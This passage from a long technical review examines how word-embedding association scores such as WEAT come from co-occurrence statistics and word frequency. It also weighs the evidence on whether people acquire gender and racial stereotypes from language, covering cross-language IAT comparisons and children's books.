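This finding concerns how far a word's vector moves between decades, which association scores do not use. But the scores still depend on how accurate the vectors are within each decade. The results for gender are probably the safest, because words such as "he" and "she" are extremely common in every period. Results that depend on uncommon surnames or rare trait words are more doubtful. Shuffling the texts would be a useful control here too, because any trend that remained in the shuffled text could not be due to history.

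## Which patterns in text produce the scores?

Every association score starts from counts of which words occur near each other. Researchers have traced scores back to these counts by analyzing the mathematics of word2vec, and by deleting articles from a corpus and retraining the vectors. They have also found that a score can partly reflect how common a word is, regardless of what writers associate it with.

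### From counts to vectors

Raw counts favour common words, which occur near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would if words were scattered at random:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))]

Suppose a small corpus contains one million pairs of a word and a neighbour. "Nurse" is the word in 1,000 pairs, "she" is the neighbour in 10,000, and "he" is the neighbour in 30,000. By chance, "nurse" would occur about 10 times with "she" and 30 times with "he". Suppose the actual counts are 40 and 30. These counts are fairly similar, but "nurse" occurs with "she" four times as often as chance predicts, which gives a PMI of log 4, or 1.39, and with "he" only as often as chance predicts, which gives a PMI of log 1, or zero.

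Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), showed that the skip-gram version of word2vec arrives at these same quantities without ever calculating them. It keeps two vectors for each word, one for when it is the current word and another, the context vector, for when it is a neighbour. Training raises the dot product of the two vectors (their cosine multiplied by both lengths) whenever the pair occurs in the text. It lowers the dot product whenever the program draws the neighbour at random as a negative sample. If the program draws k negative samples for every true neighbour, the two pressures balance when

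w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

With k = 5, there are 40 real pairs of "nurse" and "she" and about 50 random ones, so the dot product settles at log (40/50), or −0.22. This is 1.39 minus log 5. For "he", there are 30 real pairs and 150 random ones, so the dot product is −1.61. The gap is still 1.39, because the formula subtracts the same log k from both.

Training implicitly factorizes a table of PMI values, each reduced by log k, with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. It finds two much smaller tables, the word vectors and the context vectors, whose product approximates the full table. The match is exact only if the vectors are long enough. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words gives a table of about 36 billion cells. With k = 5, vectors of 500 numbers missed the best possible value of the training objective by 36%, and vectors of 1,000 numbers by 7%. When the vectors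 cannot reproduce every cell, training prioritizes frequent pairs and fits rare words less closely.

GloVe factorizes a similar table, which contains the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts. It also learns a constant for each word. Some researchers suspect that these constants approximate the logarithm of each word's frequency. If so, GloVe's table is also close to a PMI table.

### Words that never meet

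Levy and Goldberg's formula relates one word's vector to another word's context vector, but WEAT compares two word vectors. These are similar when the two words have similar rows in the PMI table, which happens when they share neighbours. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, give the example of "Toronto" and "Melbourne". With invented PMI values for four neighbours, the rows could be:

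| | city | airport | snow | surf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Melbourne | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The dot product of the rows is 8 and each row has a length of 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. The rows could be this similar even if no sentence in the corpus mentioned both cities.

The vector for "nurse" can end up close to the vector for "she" in two ways. Writers may refer to nurses as "she", which is direct co-occurrence. The two words may also share neighbours such as "pregnant" or "daughter", which is an indirect link. GloVe mixes the two more thoroughly than word2vec does, because its standard vector for each word is the sum of a word vector and a context vector. The similarity between two such sums includes products of one word's word vector with the other's context vector, and these products reflect direct co-occurrence.

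To see how far direct co-occurrence alone would go, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, replaced the vectors with a difference between two PMI values:

score(w) = PMI(w, female words) − PMI(w, male words) = log [P(w | female words) / P(w | male words)]

In English Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.32, which means it was 3.7 times as likely to occur near a female word as near a male one, allowing for how common each set of words is. The researchers then repeated the comparisons of occupations and first names with US gender statistics. For occupations, the correlation was 0.69 with the PMI score and 0.71 with both skip-gram and GloVe vectors. For names, it was 0.78 with the PMI score and 0.75 with both kinds of vector. Sentences that mention a job near a gendered word evidently contain most of the information about who does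 that job.

Vectors may do more than record those sentences. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared how strongly words are associated with gender in Wikipedia and in skip-gram vectors trained on it. They measured the association in the vectors by projecting each word onto the difference between pairs such as "woman" and "man". In theory, this projection is a multiple of the logarithm in the PMI score, so the two measurements should agree if the vectors reproduce the PMI table perfectly. The accompanying table shows the average strength of association, ignoring direction.

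| Words | Number | In the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Chosen at random from the rest | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The random words were no more gendered in the vectors than in the text, but the other two groups were about twice as gendered. "Nurse" scored 0.190 in the female direction in the text and 1.047 in the vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to shared contexts, which pull related words together when the vectors are too short to keep every detail of the table. The researchers had to estimate some constants to calculate the figures for the text, but an error in those constants would rescale all three groups in much the same way, so it could not explain why only two of them changed. Individual words can differ from their group. "Doctor",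 for example, was less gendered in the vectors than in the text.

### Deleting articles and retraining

These comparisons are correlational. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet and colleagues instead changed the text and measured how the score changed. They trained GloVe vectors on two corpora, the Simple English Wikipedia and 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. They used one test that compares how science and arts words associate with male and female words, and another that compares how instruments and weapons associate with pleasant and unpleasant words.

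Retraining the vectors once for every article would take far too long. The researchers therefore subtracted each article's counts from the co-occurrence table and estimated how the vectors of the test words would move if everything else in GloVe stayed fixed. To check the method, they removed sets of articles, retrained five times for each set, and compared the actual scores with the predicted ones. The predictions accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual scores for every combination of corpus and test.

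In the New York Times, the effect size for science and arts was 1.14, with science closer to the male words. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the effect, or 0.07% of the total, reversed its direction. Removing the top 10,000, which the researchers had identified with GloVe, also lowered the effect size in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11. Removing 10,000 articles at random made no significant difference to the GloVe result in any of six attempts. The association is therefore spread widely enough to survive the loss of random articles, but removing a small, carefully chosen set can reverse it.

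Most of the influential articles had the content one would expect. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the association, and an article headed "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened it. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers" because "astronomy" is the rarest word in the science list and "hers" is the rarest in the female list. The rarer a test word was, the more its position shifted when articles were removed (r² = 0.828 with the logarithm of frequency). WEAT gives every word in a list equal weight, so a few articles that move one rare word can change the whole score.

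Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words, only synonyms for them alongside male or female words. These articles affected the score through the contexts that the synonyms share with the science and arts words. A simpler method, which ranked documents by their effect on a table of PMI values with negative values set to zero, missed much of the influence. In the Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten documents it ranked highest lowered the effect size by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten identified by Brunet and colleagues' method.

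### Does WEAT overestimate associations?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the test can report an association that is not in the text, partly because cosine similarity depends on how common the words are. Suppose that "door" occurs with "he" and "she" exactly as often as chance predicts. In idealized skip-gram vectors, it then has the same dot product with both. But cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, and a vector's length depends on how often the word occurs. If both dot products are 2, the vector for "door" has a length of 2, and the vectors for "he" and "she" have lengths of 4 and 5, the cosines are 0.25 and 0.20. "Door" then gets an association score of 0.05, even though the text does not associate it with either gender.

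This error affects the score of a single word more than it affects WEAT, where an equal error in the score for "curtain" would cancel it out. The error favours whichever attribute list has the shorter vectors, so it could hide a real association as easily as create a false one. The argument therefore shows that WEAT can be wrong, but not that it always overestimates.

Their second argument concerns tests with one target word per list, where the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference between the words. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Ethayarajh and colleagues describe both results as highly significant because the p-value was zero, but it could not have been below 0.5 if ties had been counted. The original tests used longer lists and avoid this extreme, but the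 reversal shows how much a result can depend on a single pair of attribute words.

### Scores from shuffled text

If a score depends on how common a word is, it should persist in a text that has no associations. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) created such a text by shuffling all the words of the English Wikipedia. This kept each word's frequency the same but made its neighbours random. They made five shuffled versions, trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors on each, and averaged every word's association with eight female words relative to eight male ones.

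The scores should have been close to zero. Instead, words that occurred more than about 10,000 times were closer to the male words. The difference was large relative to the spread of the scores, and it grew with frequency. Rare words were closer to the female words in GloVe and slightly closer to the male words in skip-gram. The real Wikipedia produced a similar pattern. This is probably because vectors encode frequency as well as meaning. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times, so very common words resemble "he" partly because "he" is also very common.

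In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) tried 78 combinations of algorithm and settings on shuffled text, and similarity depended on word frequency in all of them. They also made "he" rarer in real Wikipedia text by deleting random sentences that contained it, which leaves the mix of contexts around "he" roughly unchanged. When "he" became rare enough, GloVe placed "war" and "battle" closer to "she" than it placed "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". Skip-gram changed less, and mainly among very common words. They found similar distortions when they varied the frequency of "european" relative to "african" and of "poor" relative to "rich".

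The most extreme version of this experiment made "he" more than 300 times rarer than "she", whereas "he" is about 3.4 times as common in the real corpus. This version shows how frequency can affect the scores, but not how much it normally does. The shuffled text is better evidence of the normal effect because it keeps the natural frequencies.

### Is the language of the web male by default?

The shuffled text offers another explanation for a result in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022). The researchers scored the most frequent words in two sets of vectors trained on web text, one from GloVe and one from fastText, an extension of word2vec. The table shows the share of words that were closer to the male words than to the female ones.

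| Most frequent words | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

Caliskan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the English-speaking web treats men as the default. That may be true, but vectors trained on shuffled text also place common words nearer to the male words, so we would expect the trend in the table even if writers used common words equally for both sexes. The greater frequency of "he" is itself evidence of a male default, and researchers can measure it just by counting words.

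The results for parts of speech are mixed. In GloVe, the 10,000 most frequent female-leaning words included 857 adjectives, compared with 495 among the 10,000 most frequent male-leaning words. In fastText the difference was much smaller (570 and 524). Verbs made up only about 6% of the male-leaning words in both GloVe and fastText, and in GloVe there were more verbs among the female-leaning words (769, compared with 594), although the paper's summary describes the top male words as typically verbs.

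The findings about meaning are harder to attribute to frequency. When the researchers grouped the most frequent words with a clear gender association, the male groups included engineering, sport, religion and war, and the female groups included appearance, cooking and sexual content. Frequency doesn't obviously explain why cooking is in a female group and engineering in a male one. Across nearly 20,000 words that people had rated, female words in GloVe were slightly more pleasant (a rank correlation of 0.07) and male words more dominant (0.20). Frequency alone would make male words the more pleasant ones, because common words tend to be both more pleasant and closer to the male words.

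### Rare names and unpleasant words

Word frequency is most troublesome in tests of valence because people use positive words more often than negative ones. Vectors that encode frequency will therefore tend to place rare words nearer to unpleasant words. A rare name could then score as unpleasant even if nobody had written anything bad about people with that name.

van Loon and colleagues found this problem in 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas in the United States. They trained word2vec on a mixture of tweets from all the areas, then continued the training separately with 500,000 tweets from each. For each area, they ran a WEAT with European American and African American names and pleasant and unpleasant words, and compared the result with measures of racial attitudes. The table gives the standardized regression coefficients, where the first column is equivalent to a simple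 correlation.

| Measure | No controls | Controlling for Black share of population | Controlling for relative frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average race IAT | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Stated preference for white people | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

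All five correlations are significant without controls, and they remain significant after controlling for several variables, including poverty, education and population density. None is significant after controlling for how often the African American names occur relative to the other names. A researcher who had used only the first set of controls would have concluded that tweets reflect local prejudice.

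Three of the correlations were also in the wrong direction from the start, since areas with more racial resentment had less negative associations in their tweets. Differences in who was surveyed may explain this. The IAT and stated preferences covered all visitors to the Project Implicit website, including Black visitors, who probably lowered the averages in areas with large Black populations. The two survey measures covered only white people, who may be more resentful in those same areas. If so, all four correlations could result from the size of the local Black population, which also determines how often people mention the names.

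van Loon and colleagues call the anti-Black association in their data a complete artifact, which goes somewhat further than the regressions can show. They analysed differences between areas, so they did not test whether the association in the country as a whole would disappear if the two sets of names were equally common. Frequency may also influence people. Caliskan and colleagues point to the mere exposure effect, the finding that people come to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. Vectors and people could therefore both react badly to rare names, and the match between them would be real. But it would reflect unfamiliarity and not what writers express about Black people.

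### Which results are at risk?

The tests that use names are the most vulnerable to distortion by word rarity, because rare names have poorly determined vectors and the names of a minority are usually rarer than those of the majority. Two of these tests, on race and age, were also the only ones of the original eight whose results differed much between GloVe and word2vec. The association of men's names with work and women's names with family may have a related weakness. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) reproduced it with the original names, but found only minor differences between the sexes with a much longer list of baby names. The paper did not test whether the rarity of the added names explained the change.

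Word frequency probably affects the flower and insect results least. Frequency can separate two target lists only if one is more common than the other, and both lists mix common words such as "rose" and "fly" with rare ones such as "zinnia" and "weevil". The effect size was also almost the same in GloVe and word2vec, which encode frequency differently. The occupation results fall between the extremes. The imbalance between "he" and "she" can shift the score of any job, but the PMI score predicted the gender makeup of occupations almost as well as vectors did. Frequency encoded in the vectors is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the result.

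The PMI score has two advantages as a check. It showed no clear dependence on frequency in the shuffled Wikipedia, although it leaned slightly towards the male words at all frequencies. It also has a confidence interval, based mainly on the number of times the word occurs near each set of attribute words:

standard error ≈ √(1/f₁ + 1/f₂)

For the invented counts of 40 and 30, the standard error is 0.24, so the score of 1.39 has a 95% interval from 0.91 to 1.86. At those limits, "nurse" is about 2.5 to 6.4 times as likely to occur near "she" as near "he". The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats every co-occurrence as independent even though one long article about a nurse can contribute dozens. For most occupations in Wikipedia, the interval excluded zero. In a permutation test that reshuffled the sixteen gender words, only two occupations had a significant association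 in the skip-gram scores.

The PMI score is limited because it depends on the words occurring together. It cannot use synonyms or other shared contexts, and a rare name may never appear near any of the pleasant words on a list. The interval will then be very wide, which correctly reflects the uncertainty, but the score cannot show whether the association exists.

Researchers who want to keep using vectors can match the words for frequency. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing attribute lists with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents at random until the two lists are equally common, though they acknowledge that this is difficult with long lists. *A historical evaluation of the disease avoidance theory of xenophobia* (2023) applies the same idea to target words. It reports that the names of native groups were closer to words for disgust than the names of non-native groups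 were, and rules out frequency as the explanation because the two sets of names did not differ significantly in frequency. With short lists, however, even a considerable difference in frequency may not be statistically significant, so it is safer to match the names one by one or to include frequency in the regression, as van Loon and colleagues did.

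## Do people acquire these associations from language?

When researchers ask children to draw a scientist, about 60% of kindergartners draw a man, and by high school about 80% of students do. Caliskan and Lewis cite these figures when they ask where stereotypes come from. Children might notice that most of the scientists they see are men, or pick up the association from the way people talk.

A match between word vectors and human associations has at least three explanations. People who associate science with men may reveal this in their writing. People may also learn the association from text, by repeatedly reading "he" near "scientist". Or the social world may shape both people's associations and what they write; for example, if most scientists are men, people will notice and writers will report it. These explanations are compatible, and Caliskan and Lewis consider it almost certain that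 people's associations shape text to some extent.

If people's associations shape text but not the reverse, models still absorb human associations in the plainest sense, because the associations existed in people first and are reflected in what they write. If text also shapes people's associations, people and models learn partly from the same material, so the match between them is also some evidence about how people learn. The claim that models absorb human associations is weakest if the social world shapes both text and people's associations, because a model could then match people just by picking up facts that writers report, such as who does which job.

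### The causal embedding hypothesis

The causal embedding hypothesis, as Caliskan and Lewis call it, holds that people acquire some of their associations from the co-occurrence statistics of the language they hear and read. For example, a child who hears "scientist" more often near words for men than near words for women may come to link scientists with men, even if nobody ever compares men with women. This route is less obvious than adopting the stereotype from an explicit claim, such as "Men make better scientists than women."

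The hypothesis is about what information people use, not which algorithm they run. Caliskan and Lewis compare it to an ideal observer analysis, in which researchers work out what a perfect learner could extract from the available information and then ask whether people use that information. Word vectors show roughly what such a learner could extract from text. The hypothesis would still be true if people used the same co-occurrences in a way that has nothing in common with word2vec.

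Bhatia and Walasek make the stronger claim that the human-like attitudes of word-vector models imply that people's implicit attitudes come from "the same mechanisms" as other kinds of thinking that such models help explain. This does not follow from the similarity between models and people alone, since two systems can have the same associations for different reasons.

People have some of the abilities the hypothesis requires. Eight-month-old infants can find word boundaries in continuous speech by tracking which sounds occur together. But tracking neighbouring sounds is much simpler than learning a stereotype from patterns spread over thousands of conversations.

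The hypothesis also predicts that people exposed to different language will have different associations. Caliskan and Lewis point out that white Americans tend to favour white people on implicit measures, while Black Americans show no such preference or the opposite one, and that the two groups may hear partly different language. But the two groups also differ in their experiences and in which group is their own, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of language.

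### Twenty-five languages

Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, tested the prediction on a larger scale. They measured how strongly text in each language associates men with careers and women with family, then compared the results with IAT scores from 656,636 people in countries where those languages dominate.

Native speakers translated the test words for every language except Filipino, for which Lewis and Lupyan used dictionaries. The original test uses first names such as "John" and "Amy", which have no real translations, so the researchers replaced them with words such as "man" and "woman". In languages with grammatical gender, a word may also be closer to other words of its own gender for purely grammatical reasons. Spanish, for example, has "niños" for male children and "niñas" for female children, so the researchers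 compared "hombre" (man) only with "niños" and "mujer" (woman) only with "niñas".

Grammar can distort such tests badly. Caliskan and Lewis describe a Polish test of gender and science that came out backwards because most of the science words were feminine nouns. After researchers removed the direction of grammatical gender from the vectors, the result matched the IAT. A Turkish test also came out backwards, although Turkish has no grammatical gender. Caliskan and Lewis suggest that the vectors may have been poor, or that Turkish text mentions gender too rarely to give a clear signal.

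In 22 of the 25 languages, text associated men with careers and women with family. The strength of this association, measured with vectors trained on Wikipedia, correlated with speakers' average IAT scores at 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.74). Vectors trained on film and television subtitles, which were available for only 20 languages, gave a correlation of 0.50. The association measured with either set of vectors was not significantly related to how strongly participants said they associated careers and family with each gender.

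The number of tests makes the study look more precise than it is. About 83% of the participants were in the United States, and they all contribute to a single data point, English. The correlation depends on 25 languages, which are not independent. Fifteen are Indo-European, including six Germanic and five Romance languages, and the sample covers only eight language families. With eight independent observations, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. The true number of independent observations is presumably between eight and 25, so the evidence is weaker than the published interval suggests.

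Both measurements also have weaknesses. Across the 20 languages with both kinds of text, the scores from Wikipedia and subtitles correlated at only 0.51, so a language's score depends a good deal on which text is used. The participants all took the IAT in English. Lewis and Lupyan argue that this makes their result conservative, because an English test should weaken any effect of the participants' own language. But being less familiar with names such as "Amy" could also lower participants' scores, regardless of their stereotypes.

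Every country showed the association, with an average D score of 0.38 across all participants. The countries differed little, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 in their average scores after the researchers adjusted for participants' age and gender and the order of the blocks. The correlation therefore concerns small differences in the association's strength, and cannot explain why every country in the sample showed it.

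### Wealth, age and working mothers

The countries differ in much more than language. Their median age correlated with their IAT scores at 0.61, more strongly than either measure of language did. Lewis and Lupyan speculate that young people in countries with older populations hear more language from older speakers, who may express more traditional views. Older populations could also affect people's associations in other ways, such as through the families and workplaces they see. The published correlations imply that the Wikipedia measure of language would still correlate with IAT scores at about 0.43 after controlling for median age, so age is unlikely to fully explain that relationship.

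Wealth is another possible cause. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (2023) reports that text contains stronger gender stereotypes in countries that are richer and more individualistic. It uses a much larger sample, with vectors for 82 languages from Wikipedia and 75 from web text. Lewis and Lupyan also found that the association in text was stronger in countries with a higher income per person, but language still predicted IAT scores after they controlled for income and median age together. That result weakens the wealth explanation, but with so few languages they could control for few of the other differences between, say, the Netherlands and Indonesia.

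Differences in mothers' employment could also produce the correlation. *A World Full of Stereotypes?* (2021) found the association of men's names with careers and women's with family in Italian vectors but not in Swedish ones. Earlier work had found it in German and partly in French. The paper suggests that the share of mothers who work full-time may explain the difference, since it was 83% in Sweden, compared with 55.7% in France, 34.8% in Italy and 30% in Germany. Swedes also have relatively weak associations on the IAT. If children in Sweden see more mothers go to work and writers there describe more of them doing so, the associations in Swedish text would match those Swedes hold even if neither influenced the other.

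### Job titles and dialects

Lewis and Lupyan tried to separate language from culture by looking at features of language that change slowly. They translated the names of 20 occupations into each language and counted how many had different male and female forms, as "waiter" and "waitress" do in English. Speakers of languages with more of these forms had stronger implicit associations between men and careers (r = 0.57). Such forms have little to do with a writer's opinions. Someone encouraging men to become nurses in Spanish must still use a gendered word for "nurse", while someone arguing in Finnish that nursing is unsuitable for men would use a neutral one. This correlation is therefore harder to explain if language merely reflects what people think.

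The argument has some force, but speakers of related languages tend to share much of their history as well as these forms. Grammatical gender, which is even more fixed, made no significant difference to IAT scores. The paper is also inconsistent about how job titles relate to its main result. It says that languages with more gendered titles had stronger associations between gender and careers in their vectors, with correlations of 0.60 for subtitles and 0.77 for Wikipedia. In its table, those figures are instead correlations with how gendered the vectors of the job titles themselves were, which is to be expected because a word like "waitress" refers only to women. The correlations with the association between gender and careers were 0.28 and 0.18, and neither was significant. Gendered job titles are therefore unlikely to explain why associations in the text match IAT scores.

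A comparison of British and American English avoids several of these problems, because both countries are rich and their people took the tests in their own language. Lewis and Lupyan trained vectors on British and American text and used 31 IATs on varied topics, such as money and love or winter and summer. Associations that were stronger in one country's text tended to be stronger among its participants too, and the difference between the texts correlated at 0.3 with the difference between the participants across the 31 tests.

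The researchers had predicted this direction in a preregistered plan. But if each topic counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.59. The human data also included only 1,522 British tests, about 49 per topic. A statistical model of the individual scores gave a clearer result (t = −2.88), but it assumed that language had the same effect on every topic, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

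Even a firm result would not show that people learn these associations from text. People in Britain and America may think differently about money, and writers in each country would express those views. Text can also match the attitudes of people who haven't read it. Charlesworth and Cunningham found such a match between Americans' attitudes and text in 53 other languages.

### What children hear and read

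If people learn associations from language, the language they encounter early in life should contain those associations. Many children have gender associations before they can read. *Gender stereotypes in preschool* found that preschoolers' ratings put 95% of masculine words and 88% of feminine words in the same category as adults' ratings did.

Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, trained word vectors on seven collections of English text totaling more than 65 million words. They tested whether women were closer than men to words for good things, home, the arts and reading, and whether men were closer than women to words for bad things, work, science and mathematics. The table shows the average effect size for these four associations, followed by the effect size for home and work alone.

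| Source | Words (millions) | Average of four associations | Home and work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's own speech | 2.6 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Parents' speech to children | 5.8 | 0.44 | −0.13 |
| Children's books | 4.6 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| Children's films and television | 6.7 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Adults' speech to one another | 3.1 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Adults' books | 40.3 | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| Adults' films and television | 2.1 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

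All seven averages are in the expected direction, and all but those for films and television are statistically significant. The children whose speech the researchers used were about three years old on average, so the associations appear in very young children's speech.

In the same conversations, the children's words associated women with home and men with work, but their parents' words did not. This does not fit a simple account that children copy how their parents speak. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that parents at home often say things like "mommy needs to work" and "daddy comes home soon". However, each figure for home and work has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference between parents and children could easily be due to chance. The children also heard other people, stories and television.

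Charlesworth and colleagues found no significant difference between children's and adults' text on the four associations. They did find one across 170 personality traits, which were on average closer to women than to men, and more so in adults' text. They interpret this to mean that children meet weaker stereotypes about traits. But the analysis compared only the average lean towards women, so it cannot show whether the gap between a stereotypically male trait such as "strong" and a stereotypically female one such as "gentle" was smaller in children's text.

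Lewis, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *What might books be teaching young children about gender?*, a study of 247 popular books for children aged five and under. According to Caliskan and Lewis, word vectors from these books associated women with family, language and art, and men with careers and mathematics, and the effects were larger than in a similar amount of adult fiction.

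The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the data of Charlesworth and colleagues, the average effect was 0.09 larger for children's books than for adults' books, with a standard error of about 0.31, so the true effect in children's books could be much larger than in adults' books, or smaller. The studies also used different children's books. Charlesworth and colleagues used 98 published between 1820 and 1922, whereas Lewis and colleagues chose books that parents commonly read to young children today. But the modern collection has only about 202,000 words, less than a twentieth as many as the older one, and vectors trained on so little text are likely to be unreliable.

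Lewis and colleagues therefore also used a method that needs no vectors, asking 339 adults to rate 2,373 words from the books as masculine or feminine. The adults judged 30% of the words more feminine than average, including "cuddle", and 24% more masculine, including "engine". These ratings measure what adults already think rather than what the books teach. A more relevant finding is that books with more feminine content words tended to have more female names and pronouns. A child could learn from this kind of co-occurrence, but the correlation was only 0.27.

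Children may also encounter different stereotypes depending on who chooses their books. Lewis and colleagues estimated from book reviews that children are more often exposed to stereotypes about their own gender. *Sexist textbooks* (2024), an analysis of 1,255 school textbooks from 34 countries, found similar patterns, with female words closer to words about home and appearance and male words closer to words about work and achievement.

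These studies show that the associations are available to children, as the causal embedding hypothesis requires, but not that children use them. Carnegie Mellon University, where the picture-book study's lead researcher worked, noted that the study did not examine how the books influence readers' ideas about gender. The studies also do not rule out that children learn the associations from the social world, which language partly reflects. Even in the children's own speech, an occupation's closeness to male words correlated at 0.46 with the percentage of men in that job.

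### Neutral words in good and bad company

Researchers can better isolate the effect of co-occurrence by studying words that people have no particular feelings about. Most people rate "cause" as neutral, but in English text it usually comes before something bad, such as "death", "problems" or "damage", a tendency linguists call semantic prosody. If implicit associations come from the words that appear near a word, "cause" should seem slightly unpleasant, whereas it should seem neutral if they come only from what people consciously believe about it.

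*Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2022) tested eight such verbs. "Gain", "guarantee", "restore" and "provide" usually occur near pleasant words, and "cause", "commit", "ease" and "peddle" near unpleasant ones. The researchers matched them with eight control verbs that people had rated as similarly neutral but whose usual neighbours did not differ in this way. Word2vec vectors supported the selection. On the pleasant and unpleasant word lists from the flower test, the first four verbs were closer to the pleasant words and the other four to the unpleasant ones.

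The researchers used evaluative priming because the verbs do not form the two opposed categories that an IAT needs. A verb appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant then classified a noun or picture as positive or negative. People usually respond faster when the two have the same valence, so response speed reveals how they reacted to the verb. In the first experiment, 78 students classified nouns such as "sunshine" and "greed". In the second, 89 students classified pictures of things such as kittens and snakes. The table gives the average time saved when the valence of the verb, or of the words that usually accompany it, matched that of the noun or picture. These averages were calculated from the published response times.

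| Verbs shown first | Nouns | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Openly pleasant or unpleasant | not tested | 45.5 ms |
| Neutral, with pleasant or unpleasant company | 21 ms | 41.5 ms |
| Neutral controls | −12.5 ms | 2.5 ms |

When the experiment used pictures, neutral verbs that tend to appear with pleasant or unpleasant words had nearly as large an effect as openly emotional verbs such as "hate" and "comfort", and the difference was not significant. Using pictures also makes it less likely that participants were just expecting a familiar phrase. In the experiment with nouns, the researchers had already excluded words that commonly follow the verbs.

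The main weakness is that both experiments used the same eight verbs. The statistical tests allow for differences between students but not between words, so we cannot know from them whether another eight verbs would have the same effect. In the first experiment, the control verbs had a significant effect in the wrong direction. Their ratings and usual neighbours do not explain this, so other properties of individual verbs can evidently influence the results. The claim that the eight verbs are neutral is also slightly uncertain. "Restore" had an average rating of 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 9 and "cause" 5.1, and a comparison of four words with four others could detect only a large difference. However, the control verbs had similar ratings, so the ratings are unlikely to explain the effect.

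Hauser and Schwarz acknowledge that they did not manipulate which words appear together. People might already have had a faint negative reaction to "cause" and therefore chosen it when writing about bad outcomes. The experiments do make it less plausible that conscious opinions about these verbs shaped the text, because those opinions are too weak to account for either the text or the response times.

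### Changing what occurs together

To show that co-occurrence itself has an effect, researchers must control it, as psychologists have done with single words. Hauser and Schwarz cite a 1994 experiment in which people came to like neutral words more after repeatedly seeing them with positive words that appeared too briefly to notice. Co-occurrence can therefore create an attitude, at least in the laboratory. In ordinary text, though, words appear in sentences that also describe how things are related.

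Children are sensitive to general statements about groups. Lewis and Lupyan describe an experiment in which some children heard that "girls are" really good at a game called "gorp", while others heard that "there is a girl who is" really good at it. Children who heard the general statement were more likely to conclude that the game was for girls. This is good evidence that people learn stereotypes from language. But both sentences put a word for girls near the name of the game, so co-occurrence was almost the same and cannot explain the difference.

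Implicit attitudes also depend on more than which things occur together. In *Implicit Evaluations Reflect Causal Information*, Kurdi, Morris and Cushman showed 1,082 people a machine that dispensed rewards. Some objects made the machine work, while others were merely present when the rewards appeared. Participants' implicit evaluations reflected what caused the rewards. This suggests that people's implicit associations contain relational information that word vectors mostly lack. However, the participants watched events instead of reading text, so the result does not show that people ignore co-occurrence in language.

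The verb "ease" often appears with unpleasant words such as "pain" and "suffering", although easing them is a good thing. Seeing "ease" should make people faster to recognise something unpleasant if implicit attitudes follow co-occurrence, but something pleasant if they follow the relation the verb describes. Hauser and Schwarz report only averages over each group of four verbs, so their results do not show which happened with "ease".

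People encounter words such as "woman" and "career" many thousands of times, so Caliskan and Lewis suspect that a short laboratory session may add too little language to change an established association. They recommend much longer experiments, and historical studies of whether changes in text come before or after changes in attitudes. In 2020 they knew of no study that had compared the timing of the two. Lewis and Lupyan suggest testing bilingual people in each of their languages. If the same person's associations differed between a language whose text has a strong association and one whose text has a weak association, the cause could not be a difference in who was tested. However, people may also connect each language with different places and experiences, which could cause the difference instead.

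## How stable are the scores when words, training and geometry change?

To test whether a text associates science with men, a researcher has to choose words for science and for men, an algorithm to compute word vectors, and a formula to turn cosines into a score. Most of these choices have several reasonable options. If switching between them changes the result, the score is weak evidence about the text, and its match with human associations may be luck. Psychologists call a measure reliable if it gives the same result when they repeat it or change details like these.

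### Changing the gender words

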